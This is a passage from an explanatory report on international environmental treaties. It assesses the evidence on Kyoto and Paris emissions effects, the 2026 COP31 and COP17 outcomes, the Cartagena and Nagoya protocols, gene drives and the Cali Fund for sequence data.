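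Some of this could still be a selection effect, because governments that expected their emissions to fall had the least to lose from a cap. Aichele and Felbermayr addressed this with an instrumental variable, something that makes a country more likely to accept a cap but affects its emissions in no other way. Theirs was membership of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and war crimes. The court does not regulate emissions, but governments that favour international institutions tended both to join it and to accept a cap. Countries that had ratified the court's statute were about 44 percentage points more likely to have a Kyoto cap.

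The arithmetic is simple in the basic case. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of the court's members have caps and 30 per cent of other countries do, and that emissions grew by 4 points less among the members. If the court itself has no effect on emissions, the extra caps must explain the whole difference:

effect of a cap = 4 ÷ (0.80 − 0.30) = 8 points

Aichele and Felbermayr combined this instrument with two others, the court membership of large nearby countries and earlier population growth. They estimated that a cap reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent.

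Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso (2015), in *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?*, covered 170 countries from 1992 to 2009. They used matching, which compares each capped country with uncapped ones that resemble it on measurable characteristics, and also found a measurable cut in emissions. Almer and Winkler put the two teams' estimates at 7 to 10 per cent and argue that these estimates are spurious.

They object that the two groups were already diverging. Rich countries' emissions were fairly flat from 1980, while those of uncapped countries were rising before Kyoto. Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have changed at the same pace without the treaty, so it counts a gap that was already opening as an effect of the treaty. The court instrument may not fully solve this problem, because China and India, where emissions were growing fast, also did not join the court.

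Almer and Winkler instead built a synthetic version of each of 15 capped Western countries, matching its emissions back to 1980. They drew the comparison units first from uncapped middle- and high-income countries, and then from American states. They counted a gap between actual and synthetic emissions as significant only if it stood out more than the gaps for all 19 uncapped comparison units. In their main results, the only significant cut was 12 per cent, in Belgium in 2005. Finland, Norway and Spain emitted significantly more than their synthetic versions in four or more years. Moving the assumed start of the treaty's effect to 1997 or 2004 changed the results little.

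This is weaker evidence against Kyoto than it looks, because some of the synthetic countries are implausible. In the comparison with uncapped countries, French emissions in 2010 are 55 points above those of synthetic France, on a scale where 100 is the level at ratification. Kyoto cannot have raised French emissions that much. Since even this gap was not statistically significant, the test has little chance of detecting a cut of 7 points. The American states fit better before ratification, but several of them adopted climate laws in these years, which would hide part of any effect.

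Nada Maamoun also used synthetic control and found a cut in emissions of about 7 per cent. In the Climate Foresight interview *Yes, it was a success*, she explains that earlier work often judged countries one at a time, while she judged them as a group. Pooling averages out errors peculiar to one country, so a small effect is easier to see. But pooling can't fully explain why her result differs from Almer and Winkler's, because they averaged their countries too, and actual emissions still matched or slightly exceeded the synthetic ones. The choice of comparison countries probably matters at least as much.

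*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* used a newer form of synthetic control and left out the main recipients of Clean Development Mechanism money, such as China and India, because Kyoto had also affected them. It found no detectable effect from Kyoto. As a check, it applied the method to the Kigali Amendment on HFCs and found a sharp fall in emissions, so the method can detect a large effect. But the European Union had been limiting HFC sales by law since 2015, before Kigali, so the fall may reflect European law as well as the treaty.

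Overall, the studies suggest that Kyoto cut capped countries' own emissions by between zero and roughly 7 per cent. The countries with caps produced a little over a quarter of world emissions in 2005 (the sum of the shares listed in the conference paper), so a 7 per cent cut would have been worth less than 2 per cent of the total. By comparison, world carbon dioxide emissions grew by about a third between 1995 and 2007.

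### Emissions that moved abroad

A country can also cut its emissions by closing a steelworks and importing the steel. Its carbon footprint counts the emissions from everything its residents consume or invest in, wherever it was made:

footprint = domestic emissions + emissions from making imports − emissions from making exports

Aichele and Felbermayr traced goods and their components through trade data to calculate the carbon footprints of 40 countries. They found that Kyoto caps had not lowered footprints, but had raised the carbon in capped countries' net imports, relative to domestic emissions, by about 17 percentage points. On these estimates, carbon leakage, the movement of emissions to countries without limits, cancelled the whole domestic cut.

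The timing makes this finding less certain. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just before most countries ratified Kyoto, and its exports then grew very quickly. Dropping China from the sample did not change the result, but every other country's imports still include Chinese goods. However, American imports from China also surged, and the United States was in the uncapped group, so Chinese exports alone would have raised imports in both capped and uncapped countries.

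Kyoto had no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members. The closest thing today is a European Union law under which importers of steel, cement and some other goods have, since January 2026, owed a charge for the carbon emitted in making them. Many developing countries object to it as a unilateral trade barrier.

### Paris: pledge and review

The Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, replaced negotiated caps with pledges. Each party must submit a nationally determined contribution (NDC), its own plan for limiting emissions, every five years. It must also pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving the pledge and report on its emissions and progress. Rich countries must provide climate finance to poorer ones, though the agreement sets no amount. These obligations are binding, but the emissions target in each pledge is not.

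Negotiators took great care over this distinction. Hours before the final session, American lawyers noticed that the draft said rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide emission targets. A binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent, which the US government could not get. The organisers changed the word to "should" and called it a technical correction.

The Paris Agreement has a compliance committee, but it can only advise and assist. A government that submits a weak pledge, or misses a strong one, faces only criticism. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice somewhat narrowed governments' freedom to set their own pledges, advising that pledges must reflect a party's highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing adequately to the temperature goal. The opinion is not binding, but campaigners can use it in national courts.

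The Paris Agreement could start quickly because new pledges need no ratification. It entered into force in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption, and imposed duties on rich and poor countries alike. Every five years, its parties hold a global stocktake, which compares their combined efforts with the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The first stocktake ended in 2023 at COP28 in Dubai, where the parties agreed to transition away from fossil fuels and to triple renewable energy capacity by 2030. Governments were supposed to take the outcome into account in their pledges for 2035.

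The Paris Agreement gives governments very wide discretion over their pledges. China's early pledge limited carbon dioxide per unit of economic output, so its emissions could keep rising with its economy. In 2025 it promised an absolute cut for the first time, of 7 to 10 per cent by 2035, but measured it from a future peak whose level it did not state. Five-yearly pledges should let governments raise their targets as technology gets cheaper, without waiting for an amendment, but many have not done so. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, pointed out that countries on track to meet their targets have typically set targets much weaker than current trends would achieve, so meeting them is not evidence that the agreement has reduced emissions.

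Paris is even harder to evaluate than Kyoto because almost every country joined. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compared countries with stringent pledges, meaning absolute and unconditional limits on nearly all greenhouse gases, with countries whose pledges were looser. It found no detectable difference attributable to the treaty between 2016 and 2022. The paper's explanation is that a government that breaks its pledge still benefits from other countries' efforts to protect the climate, so the only threat it faces is that the whole effort will collapse. The statistical result is narrower than that theory, because the comparison would miss any change in expectations that Paris caused everywhere, including in countries with loose pledges.

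### Warming projections since 2015

*UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, says that when states adopted the Paris Agreement, warming was projected to reach 3 to 3.5°C by 2100. *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, from e-mc2.gr, gives a pre-Paris figure of up to 5°C, but that was the upper end of what scientists thought possible. Measuring progress from 5°C makes the treaty look far more successful than measuring from 3.5°C.

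The current figures come from UNEP's annual emissions gap reports and from Climate Action Tracker's *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026), an independent assessment of governments' policies. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) compares its results with the previous year's, and Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) covers the October 2026 edition.

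| Warming by 2100 if governments… | UNEP 2024 | UNEP 2025 | UNEP 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to current policies | 3.1°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Meet their 2030 and 2035 pledges | 2.6–2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Also meet submitted, binding long-term targets | – | – | – | 2.1°C |

Changes of 0.1 or 0.2°C in warming projections from one year to the next mean little. Revised methods account for 0.1°C of UNEP's improvement in 2025. The Climate Action Tracker's estimate of warming under current policies stayed at 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024, and the Tracker attributes most of the later rise to 2.7°C to updated data. Its uncertainty range for that estimate is 2.2 to 3.4°C.

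The fall to 2.1°C depends on long-term targets, mostly promises to reach net-zero emissions around mid-century. By the OECD's count, legally binding net-zero pledges cover only 17.7 per cent of world emissions. The 2.7°C figure is a better guide to what governments are doing.

UNEP's 2026 report also compares the pledges with the cuts needed. World emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the pledges, if met in full, would cut this by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. The pathway with the smallest remaining overshoot of 1.5°C needs a 45 per cent cut, and warming would still peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before falling. Staying below 2°C needs a 24 per cent cut by 2035, according to the executive summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), so the pledges fall well short there too.

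### The treaty and cheap solar power

World emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that. Emissions in 2025 were some 8 per cent below the level of about 64 billion tonnes they would have reached at the earlier rate. This difference cannot simply be credited to Paris, because the earlier rate includes China's industrial boom of the 2000s, which was slowing before 2015, and the later rate includes the pandemic.

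Solar and wind power also became cheap. The price of solar panels had already fallen by about four-fifths between 2008 and 2015, mainly because German and other subsidies created a market and Chinese manufacturers expanded. Since Paris, both technologies have spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts predicted, according to UNEP's summary. In 2025 renewables generated more of the world's electricity than coal for the first time, according to NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years*, and the Climate Action Tracker calculates that clean sources met all the growth in electricity demand.

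If the treaty were the main cause of progress, one would expect the outlook to improve after each round of pledges. The latest round is a fairly clean test, and the outlook did not improve. The Climate Action Tracker put warming under the 2030 and 2035 targets at 2.6°C both before and after governments submitted their 2035 pledges, and it describes overall climate action as having stalled for five years. One would also expect fairly even progress across sectors, because Paris covers them all, but progress is concentrated in electricity and increasingly in vehicles, where substitutes became cheap. Methane emissions, which come largely from farming, fossil fuels and waste, rose by 3.5 per cent between 2020 and 2023. Farming is also politically difficult to regulate, so this is only suggestive, but the pattern fits falling prices better than treaty pressure.

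The effect of the climate treaties is hard to separate completely from that of cheaper solar power, because governments helped to bring down its price, some of them partly to meet climate commitments. Germany passed its main subsidy law in 2000, when it already had a Kyoto target. Bill Hare, who heads the think tank Climate Analytics, argues that Paris "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations". The OECD calls the agreement "critical" to progress so far. Neither compares the outcome with what would have happened without Paris. UNEP also points to evidence that national climate policies have reduced emissions, but this does not show that governments adopted those policies because of the treaty.

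Most of the improvement since 2015 therefore probably comes from cheaper technology and from subsidies that governments would have paid anyway. Paris may well have helped modestly by giving governments a common goal and a regular deadline, but nobody has measured its effect. Projected warming under current policies has fallen by 0.2 to 0.8°C, depending on the starting figure, partly because the method changed.

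### The American withdrawals

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first exit lasted from November 2020 to February 2021. President Trump ordered a second on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The United States is also leaving the UNFCCC, with effect in 2027, which no other country has ever done.

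The US government has also dropped the pledge it submitted in 2024. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reports that UNEP blamed this for worsening the outlook, and that UNEP's estimate of warming under countries' pledges rose by 0.3°C in a year. The Climate Action Tracker finds that removing the American pledge and net-zero target adds only 0.06 to 0.07°C, so most of the rise must have other causes, probably including revised methods. The direct effect on the projections is small partly because few analysts expected the United States to meet its targets, and partly because its share of world emissions is shrinking.

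The United States has faced no penalty under either treaty for leaving. Leaving does not put its trade at risk, and it has stopped paying climate finance. Other governments have so far stayed in, but the Climate Action Tracker lists Canada and New Zealand alongside the United States as rolling back their climate policies.

A future president could rejoin Paris with a letter to the United Nations, as President Biden did in 2021, and the United States would be back in 30 days. Leaving the convention makes this harder, because only its parties can join the Paris Agreement. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether a president could rely on that vote to rejoin or would need a new two-thirds vote. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and some diplomats are already looking to the 2028 presidential election, according to *The U.S. Quit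 Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026). But for the second year in a row, no American delegation attended the annual conference.

### COP31 and the consensus rule

That conference, COP31, met in Antalya, Turkey, from 9 November 2026 and ended two days late, on 22 November. It was the first COP since 2009 to finish without a cover decision, the political statement that sums up what governments have agreed. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) reports that oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels. More than 130 countries then refused a text that omitted fossil fuels and gave carbon capture a strong role.

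Other observers blame the European Union. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, write that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text referred to moving away from fossil fuels, while many developing countries were ready to accept the text despite its weakness on finance. Both accounts come from interested parties, since the Parliament belongs to one side of the dispute and Third World Network, which published Chatterjee and Kung's, campaigns for developing countries. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the text in the final hours.

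The collapse did not change anyone's legal duties, because a cover decision could not have bound a government to burn less coal. The parties agreed on 36 other agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. These include moving the Adaptation Fund, which pays for protection against climate damage, from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries backed a voluntary goal of meeting 35 per cent of final energy use with electricity by 2035. But governments could not agree on a proposed target of $120 billion for adaptation, on the programme for increasing emission cuts, or on guidance about what a national pledge should contain.

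These failures follow from a dispute that dates from the first COP. The convention let the parties adopt their own voting rules, but oil exporters and others objected to majority voting, and the rules have remained a draft ever since. Without an agreed voting rule, nearly everything needs consensus, so a handful of governments can keep a sentence out of even a non-binding statement, whereas the ozone parties can outvote objectors when they tighten a limit. Antalya has increased calls for reform, and Simon Stiell, who heads the convention's secretariat, spoke of "scope to improve, modernise and reform" the process. Decision-making was on the agenda in Antalya, but the parties could not reach consensus on it, and under the draft rules it goes automatically onto next year's agenda.

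## Biodiversity and biotechnology: the Convention on Biological Diversity and its protocols

The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) opened for signature at the same 1992 Rio summit as the climate convention. It entered into force on 29 December 1993 and has 196 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026). It covers every species, habitat and gene, and no single quantity comparable to tonnes of CFC-11 can show how they are faring. Its parties have agreed binding protocols on two fairly narrow matters, trade in genetically modified organisms and access to genetic material. For the main problem, the loss of species and habitats, they have relied on non-binding global targets.

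### Duties "as far as possible and as appropriate"

The convention aims to conserve biological diversity, keep its use sustainable, and share fairly the benefits from genetic resources, meaning useful genetic material from plants, animals and microbes. Parties must set up protected areas, restore damaged ecosystems, control invasive species and assess the environmental effects of large projects. Most of these duties apply only "as far as possible and as appropriate". In the text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, the phrase applies even to the duty to cooperate. A government that drains a wetland can argue that protecting it was not possible, and other states cannot take the dispute to court without that government's consent.

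The duties to write a national biodiversity strategy and to report on it are somewhat firmer. By 2020 nearly every party had produced at least one strategy, but this is little evidence of change in ecosystems such as wetlands.

Article 15 may be the convention's most consequential article. It gives each state authority over the genetic resources on its territory, so a foreign company needs the state's prior informed consent for access to them and must agree on terms with it. Before the convention, collectors had long treated wild plants and seeds as free for anyone to take.

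President Clinton signed the convention in 1993, but the Senate has never voted on it, so the United States cannot join either of the protocols described below.

### Cartagena: consent before the first shipment

Farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. The convention already required its parties to consider a protocol on biotechnology, and they had started negotiating one. Talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 because the main grain exporters objected, and the parties adopted the Cartagena Protocol in Montreal in January 2000. According to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*, it entered into force on 11 September 2003, more than 11 years after the convention was adopted. It now has more than 170 parties.

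The protocol covers "living modified organisms", which it defines as living organisms with a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. The text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), sets out a procedure called advance informed agreement, which applies before the first shipment of an organism intended for release into the importing country's environment, such as seed for planting.

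The exporter, or its government, notifies the importing government in writing and describes the organism. The importing government has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and say whether the exporter must wait for written consent. If the exporter must wait, the importing government has 270 days from the notice to approve the import, ban it, ask for more information or give itself more time. It must base the decision on a risk assessment and, unless it consents without conditions, give reasons. If it misses a deadline, its silence does not count as consent, so never replying in effect blocks the shipment.

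Under Article 10, the importing government may also refuse an organism to avoid possible harm, even if the harm is not scientifically certain. This is a form of the precautionary approach, and exporters feared that governments would use it to disguise protectionism. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, by contrast, a country that restricts food or plants on safety grounds is expected to have scientific evidence. Negotiators did not settle whether the protocol or the WTO rules should prevail. The preamble states that the protocol does not change a party's existing obligations, but also that this statement does not subordinate the protocol to other agreements.

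The procedure has large exemptions. It does not apply to organisms in transit or to those that will stay inside a laboratory, and the protocol excludes most medicines for people. The procedure also does not apply to grain that buyers will eat, feed to animals or process, which is most of the trade. For these commodities, a government that approves a modified crop for its own market must post the decision within 15 days on the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online database. Other countries can then restrict imports under their own laws, but the exporter does not have to ask first. This is close to the position of the United States, which held that only seed shipments should need prior consent, according to SourceWatch's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*.

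The United States negotiated as part of the Miami Group, with Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile and Uruguay. Of the six, only Uruguay has since joined. Argentina signed in May 2000 but has never ratified, according to AMP EID's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity*. ISAAA, an industry-backed group that promotes biotechnology, counted 190 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 2019. The United States, Argentina and Canada grew 108 million of them, or 57 per cent. These countries got much of the text they wanted and then stayed out, with little harm to themselves. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, Cartagena lets its parties trade with non-members, as long as the trade is consistent with the protocol's objective.

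### What Cartagena changed

The Cartagena Protocol's clearest effect has been on national law. In 2003 Japan replaced voluntary guidelines with a statute known there as the Cartagena Act. From 2001 UNEP, with international funding, helped more than 100 developing countries, many of which had no biosafety rules, to draft them. But drafts often stalled, and only about half of the parties later reported to the secretariat that they had a full set of measures in place. The European Union, the protocol's strongest supporter, needed little new law because it had been approving modified crops one by one since 1990. This is a common selection effect, in which states back treaties that require little change from them.

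Any effect of the protocol on trade is harder to find. The area under genetically modified crops more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2019, and China, a party since 2005, became the largest buyer of modified soybeans. Governments that have blocked imports have mostly done so for reasons other than the protocol. Kenya passed a biosafety law in 2009 to implement the protocol, but its cabinet banned modified food in 2012 because of a disputed French study on rats, and lifted the ban in 2022 during a drought.

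Vigani, Raimondi and Olper, in *International Trade and Endogenous Standards* (2012), compared the strictness of countries' rules on genetically modified organisms with the trade between them. Countries with very different rules traded significantly less with each other. Most of the effect came from rules on labelling, approval and tracing, which the Cartagena Protocol permits but mostly does not require. National rules therefore affect trade, but it is unknown how many of them exist because of the protocol.

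A WTO case showed that the protocol had little force against states outside it. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's delays in approving genetically modified crops. The EU asked the panel to take the Cartagena Protocol into account. In 2006 the panel declined, because not all WTO members were parties to the protocol, and none of the three complainants was. It also found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals.

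### Nagoya: permits for genes

By 2010, many countries had passed access laws under Article 15 but could not enforce them abroad. A company could take a plant out of Brazil without consent, develop a drug from it in Switzerland and face no consequences there. The Nagoya Protocol, adopted in October 2010 and in force since October 2014, addresses this by putting duties on the countries where the research happens.

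If a German laboratory wants soil bacteria from Kenya, it applies to the Kenyan authority for consent and negotiates terms, which might include a royalty, training for Kenyan scientists or shared authorship. Kenya then issues a permit and registers it in an online clearing-house, where it becomes an internationally recognised certificate. Germany must ensure that its users have obtained such consent, and must have at least one checkpoint, for example when a company seeks approval for a product. European Union law requires users to keep the paperwork for 20 years after they finish the work.

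Under the Nagoya Protocol, a state may choose not to require consent for access to its genetic resources, and Germany and the United Kingdom do not require it. States also choose which uses to cover, who must pay and how to punish offenders. More than 140 parties have joined the protocol, but the United States, Canada, Australia and Russia have not.

Few countries use the system much. By late 2025 the clearing-house listed about 6,300 certificates from 34 countries, and India had issued more than half of them. This total understates activity because some governments issue permits without registering them, but it also includes permits that earned nobody any money.

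The protocol has no global tally of benefits, so the evidence comes from single cases. One of the best-known cases involves rooibos, a South African plant used for tea. In 2019 the industry agreed to pay 1.5 per cent of the price that farmers receive to the Khoi and San peoples, whose knowledge of the plant it had used. The first payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand, or about $700,000. That is a substantial sum for the communities, but the agreement rests on a 2004 South African law that predates the protocol by six years, and no foreign checkpoint was involved.

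Scientists have complained that access rules impede research. In *When the Cure Kills* (*Science*, 2018), K. Divakaran Prathapan, Rohan Pethiyagoda and colleagues, with 172 co-signatories from 35 countries, argued that the rules hinder the cataloguing of species that the convention is supposed to protect. Taxonomists rarely have anything to sell, and museums need to lend specimens across borders. The WHO's influenza laboratories have also reported that access laws delayed some of the virus samples used to choose vaccine strains. Under the Nagoya Protocol, governments should simplify access for non-commercial research and allow for health emergencies, but they decide how.

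Most of this evidence is testimony, and nobody has measured how much research the permit rules have prevented. The Nagoya Protocol is also only partly to blame. India's access law, a main target of the complaint in *Science*, dates from 2002 and implements the convention itself. Still, permits have delayed researchers almost everywhere, and few payments have been documented.

### Twenty targets for 2020

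At the same 2010 meeting in Nagoya, the parties adopted 20 targets for 2020, called the Aichi targets after the surrounding prefecture. These included protecting 17 per cent of land and 10 per cent of the sea, at least halving the loss of natural habitats, and ending or reforming subsidies that harm nature. The parties set the targets through a COP decision, so the targets did not need ratification and governments that missed them did not breach the convention.

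The convention's own review, *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020), found that the world had fully met none of the 20 targets and partly met six. Splitting the targets into 60 elements gives a slightly better picture, with seven achieved, 38 showing some progress and 13 showing none or getting worse. Most of the successful elements were ones an environment ministry could deliver alone, such as designating protected areas, which by then covered at least 15 per cent of land and 7.5 per cent of the sea. Subsidies, which finance and farm ministries control, hardly changed.

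The losses might still have been worse without the convention. In *How Many Bird and Mammal Extinctions Has Recent Conservation Action Prevented?*, Friederike Bolam and colleagues (2020) used expert estimates of the probability that each of the most threatened species would have died out without conservation. They concluded that conservation had prevented 28 to 48 bird and mammal extinctions since 1993, the year the convention took effect, and that the extinction rate would otherwise have been about three to four times as high. Estimates of extinctions that did not occur are uncertain, but these species mostly had specific programmes to breed them or to control hunting or pests, which plausibly saved them.

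It is harder to show how much the convention has contributed to conservation. National parks, endangered-species laws and campaign groups all existed before 1992. Comparing members with non-members helps little, because the main non-member, the United States, has one of the strongest endangered-species laws in the world. The convention has probably helped poorer countries most, by bringing them money for conservation. Anthony Waldron and colleagues (2017), in *Reductions in Global Biodiversity Loss Predicted from Conservation Spending*, estimated that conservation spending reduced biodiversity loss by a median of 29 per cent per country across 109 countries between 1996 and 2008. It is unclear how much of that money governments would have spent without the convention.

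### Kunming-Montreal and the 2026 review

In December 2022 the parties replaced the Aichi targets with the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which has 23 targets for 2030 and four goals for 2050. The new framework is no more binding, but its designers tried to strengthen follow-up by adding common indicators, a deadline for new national plans and a global review of progress, much like the Paris Agreement's system of climate pledges. The first review took place at COP17 in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026.

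Governments have been much better at setting targets than at meeting them. Nearly 90 per cent of parties have set national targets, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026). But fewer than half of the national targets that parties had assessed were on track. Actual progress is probably worse, because governments assessed themselves and many national targets are narrower than the global ones. Dwyer (2026) reports in *COP17* that countries are falling short on 22 of the 23 global targets.

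The plans also came late. Dunne (2026) found in *COP17* that 58 per cent of countries had submitted new pledges two years after the deadline. The national reports were due on 28 February 2026, and around that date only the European Union, Lesotho, Uganda and Switzerland had sent theirs, according to Down To Earth's *Road to Yerevan*. More than 70 per cent of parties had reported by October, which suggests that an approaching review makes governments report.

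| What the framework asks for | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| New national plans by October 2024 | 58% of countries had submitted one |
| 30% of land and sea conserved by 2030 | National pledges fall well short |
| Harmful subsidies and other incentives cut by at least $500 billion a year by 2030 | About 5% of countries had set a numerical target |
| At least $20 billion a year in international finance for developing countries by 2025 | Reported public finance averaged $4.4 billion a year in 2020–2023 |

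The figures for subsidies and finance come from Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026). The size of the finance gap depends on what is counted. The OECD, including projects for which biodiversity was only one aim, counted $15.4 billion for 2022, which is still below $20 billion. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that delegates in Yerevan pointed to a 27 per cent fall in environmental funding for 2026 to 2030.

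COP17 adopted nearly 50 decisions, including the "Yerevan Pathway", its response to the review. The Convention secretariat's press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists harmful subsidies among the Pathway's priorities. But *CBD-COP17* (2026), an analysis by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German green foundation, shows that the final compromise removed the passage on harmful incentives. It instead encouraged parties to speed up work on Target 18, the subsidy target, in line with their national circumstances, priorities and capabilities. The compromise also dropped wording on reshaping the economic and financial system. The Pathway thus repeated the 1992 qualifier, even though both the Pathway and Target 18 are non-binding.

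At COP16 in Colombia in 2024, the talks ran so late that too few delegations remained to take decisions. The parties had to reconvene in Rome months later, where they finished the meeting.

### Gene editing and gene drives

Synthetic biology is a loose name for designing organisms or their genetic parts, rather than moving an existing gene from one species to another, and it has been on the convention's agenda since 2010. The Cartagena Protocol's definition of a living modified organism has held up fairly well because it refers to general laboratory techniques for handling DNA rather than to specific products. In 2017, the convention's expert group on synthetic biology concluded that the definition covered most organisms then in development.

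Gene editing can change or delete a few letters of a plant's DNA without leaving foreign DNA behind, and governments disagree about whether the result is a "novel combination" of genetic material under the protocol. The European Union's top court ruled in 2018 that edited crops count as genetically modified, although negotiators for the Union's governments and parliament agreed in December 2025 to exempt many of them. Japan, also a party, has allowed many edited crops with a notification since 2019. The protocol has no procedure for settling the question for all parties, so its rules can cover a crop in one country but not in another.

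Gene drives are a harder problem. An ordinary gene has a 50 per cent chance of passing to each offspring. An engineered drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all offspring inherit it. With a perfect drive, a mosquito passes on an ordinary copy of the gene only if both of its own copies are ordinary, so the ordinary share squares itself in each generation. If drives start as a fraction p of all copies and do the insect no harm, then:

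share of drives after n generations = 1 − (1 − p)^(2ⁿ)

Starting from 1 per cent, the share reaches 92 per cent after eight generations, which takes mosquitoes less than a year. Real drives are less efficient, and insects can evolve resistance. But a drive that made female mosquitoes infertile could, in principle, wipe out a species that carries malaria.

Advance informed agreement suits gene drives poorly because it assumes that an exporter ships an organism to a buyer whose government can refuse it. A mosquito with a gene drive would cross the border on its own. Cartagena's rules on unintentional movements would then apply, and they require the releasing state to notify and consult its neighbours if serious harm is likely, but not to obtain their consent.

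In 2016 more than 160 campaign groups asked the parties for a moratorium on gene drives. They argued that nobody could recall a drive after release and that one country would be deciding for its neighbours. African governments, whose citizens suffer most from malaria, were wary of closing off the research. In 2018 the parties agreed on a decision calling on governments to consider releases only after case-by-case risk assessment and with safeguards in place. It also calls on them, where appropriate, to seek or obtain the consent or involvement of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. Both sides claimed victory. In October 2025 a proposed moratorium on genetically engineering wild species failed by one vote at the International Union for Conservation of Nature, a separate body of governments and campaign groups.

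By the end of 2025 nobody had released an engineered gene drive in the wild, but this is weak evidence that the 2018 decision worked, because researchers were still testing drives in cages and had their own reasons for caution. In Burkina Faso, national politics decided what Target Malaria, a research consortium, could do. It released sterile modified mosquitoes without a drive in 2019, after approval under the country's biosafety law, and in August 2025 the military government ordered it to stop all its work.

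In 2000 the parties to the convention recommended against field trials of "terminator" seeds, which grow into plants whose own seeds are sterile, until scientists had adequate data. No company has ever sold them. Monsanto, the firm most associated with the idea, had already promised in 1999 not to sell them, after farmers protested.

COP17 adopted further decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms. Delegates to the convention's scientific body had disagreed about risk assessment a year earlier, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

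### Sequence data and the Cali Fund

The Nagoya Protocol regulates access to physical material. Scientists can now read an organism's genetic code and store it in a database for anyone to download. *Why digital genetic data debate matters to India’s farmers and researchers* (John and Chandrashekar, 2026) explains that negotiators call this data digital sequence information. A company can find a useful plant gene in a public database, order the DNA from a supplier and build a product without touching the plant or asking its country of origin for permission.

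Developing countries saw a loophole that could make the protocol meaningless. Scientists and richer countries replied that open databases are vital to research. Extending the permit system would also be nearly unworkable, because a single project may compare thousands of sequences from dozens of countries. The parties first took up the question in 2016. In 2022 they agreed on a shared mechanism, in which users would pay into a single fund instead of negotiating with each country, and in November 2024 they set out how it would work. The fund, called the Cali Fund, opened in February 2025.

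Large companies in sectors that use sequence data, such as drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding, should pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. For a firm with revenue of $10 billion and profits of $1.5 billion, that means $15 million or $10 million a year. At least half of the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities. The COP cannot tax companies, so payment is voluntary unless a national government makes it compulsory.

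By October 2026 the fund had collected $7,085 from three companies, according to EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026). At the 0.1 per cent rate, that corresponds to combined revenue of about $7 million, which is less than a single modest firm earns. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) notes that few countries offer companies any incentive to pay. A drug company that contributes gives up millions while its competitors use the same free databases.

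The industry has also fought the terms. Sherrington and Healy (2026), in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund*, found that the drug makers' international federation had called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. One of the industry's disputes with developing countries was still open at COP17. In its *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the Presidency asked ministers whether companies should pay on their whole revenue or only on products that use sequence data. Paying by product would cost companies less and arguably be fairer, but someone would have to trace which sequences went into which product. The parties had chosen a flat rate to avoid that tracing.

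The president's draft decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the indicative rates and invited more views on paying by product. It also proposed a new working group, which would report to COP18 in Ecuador in 2028, 12 years after the parties first took up digital sequence information.

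## Tobacco: the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control

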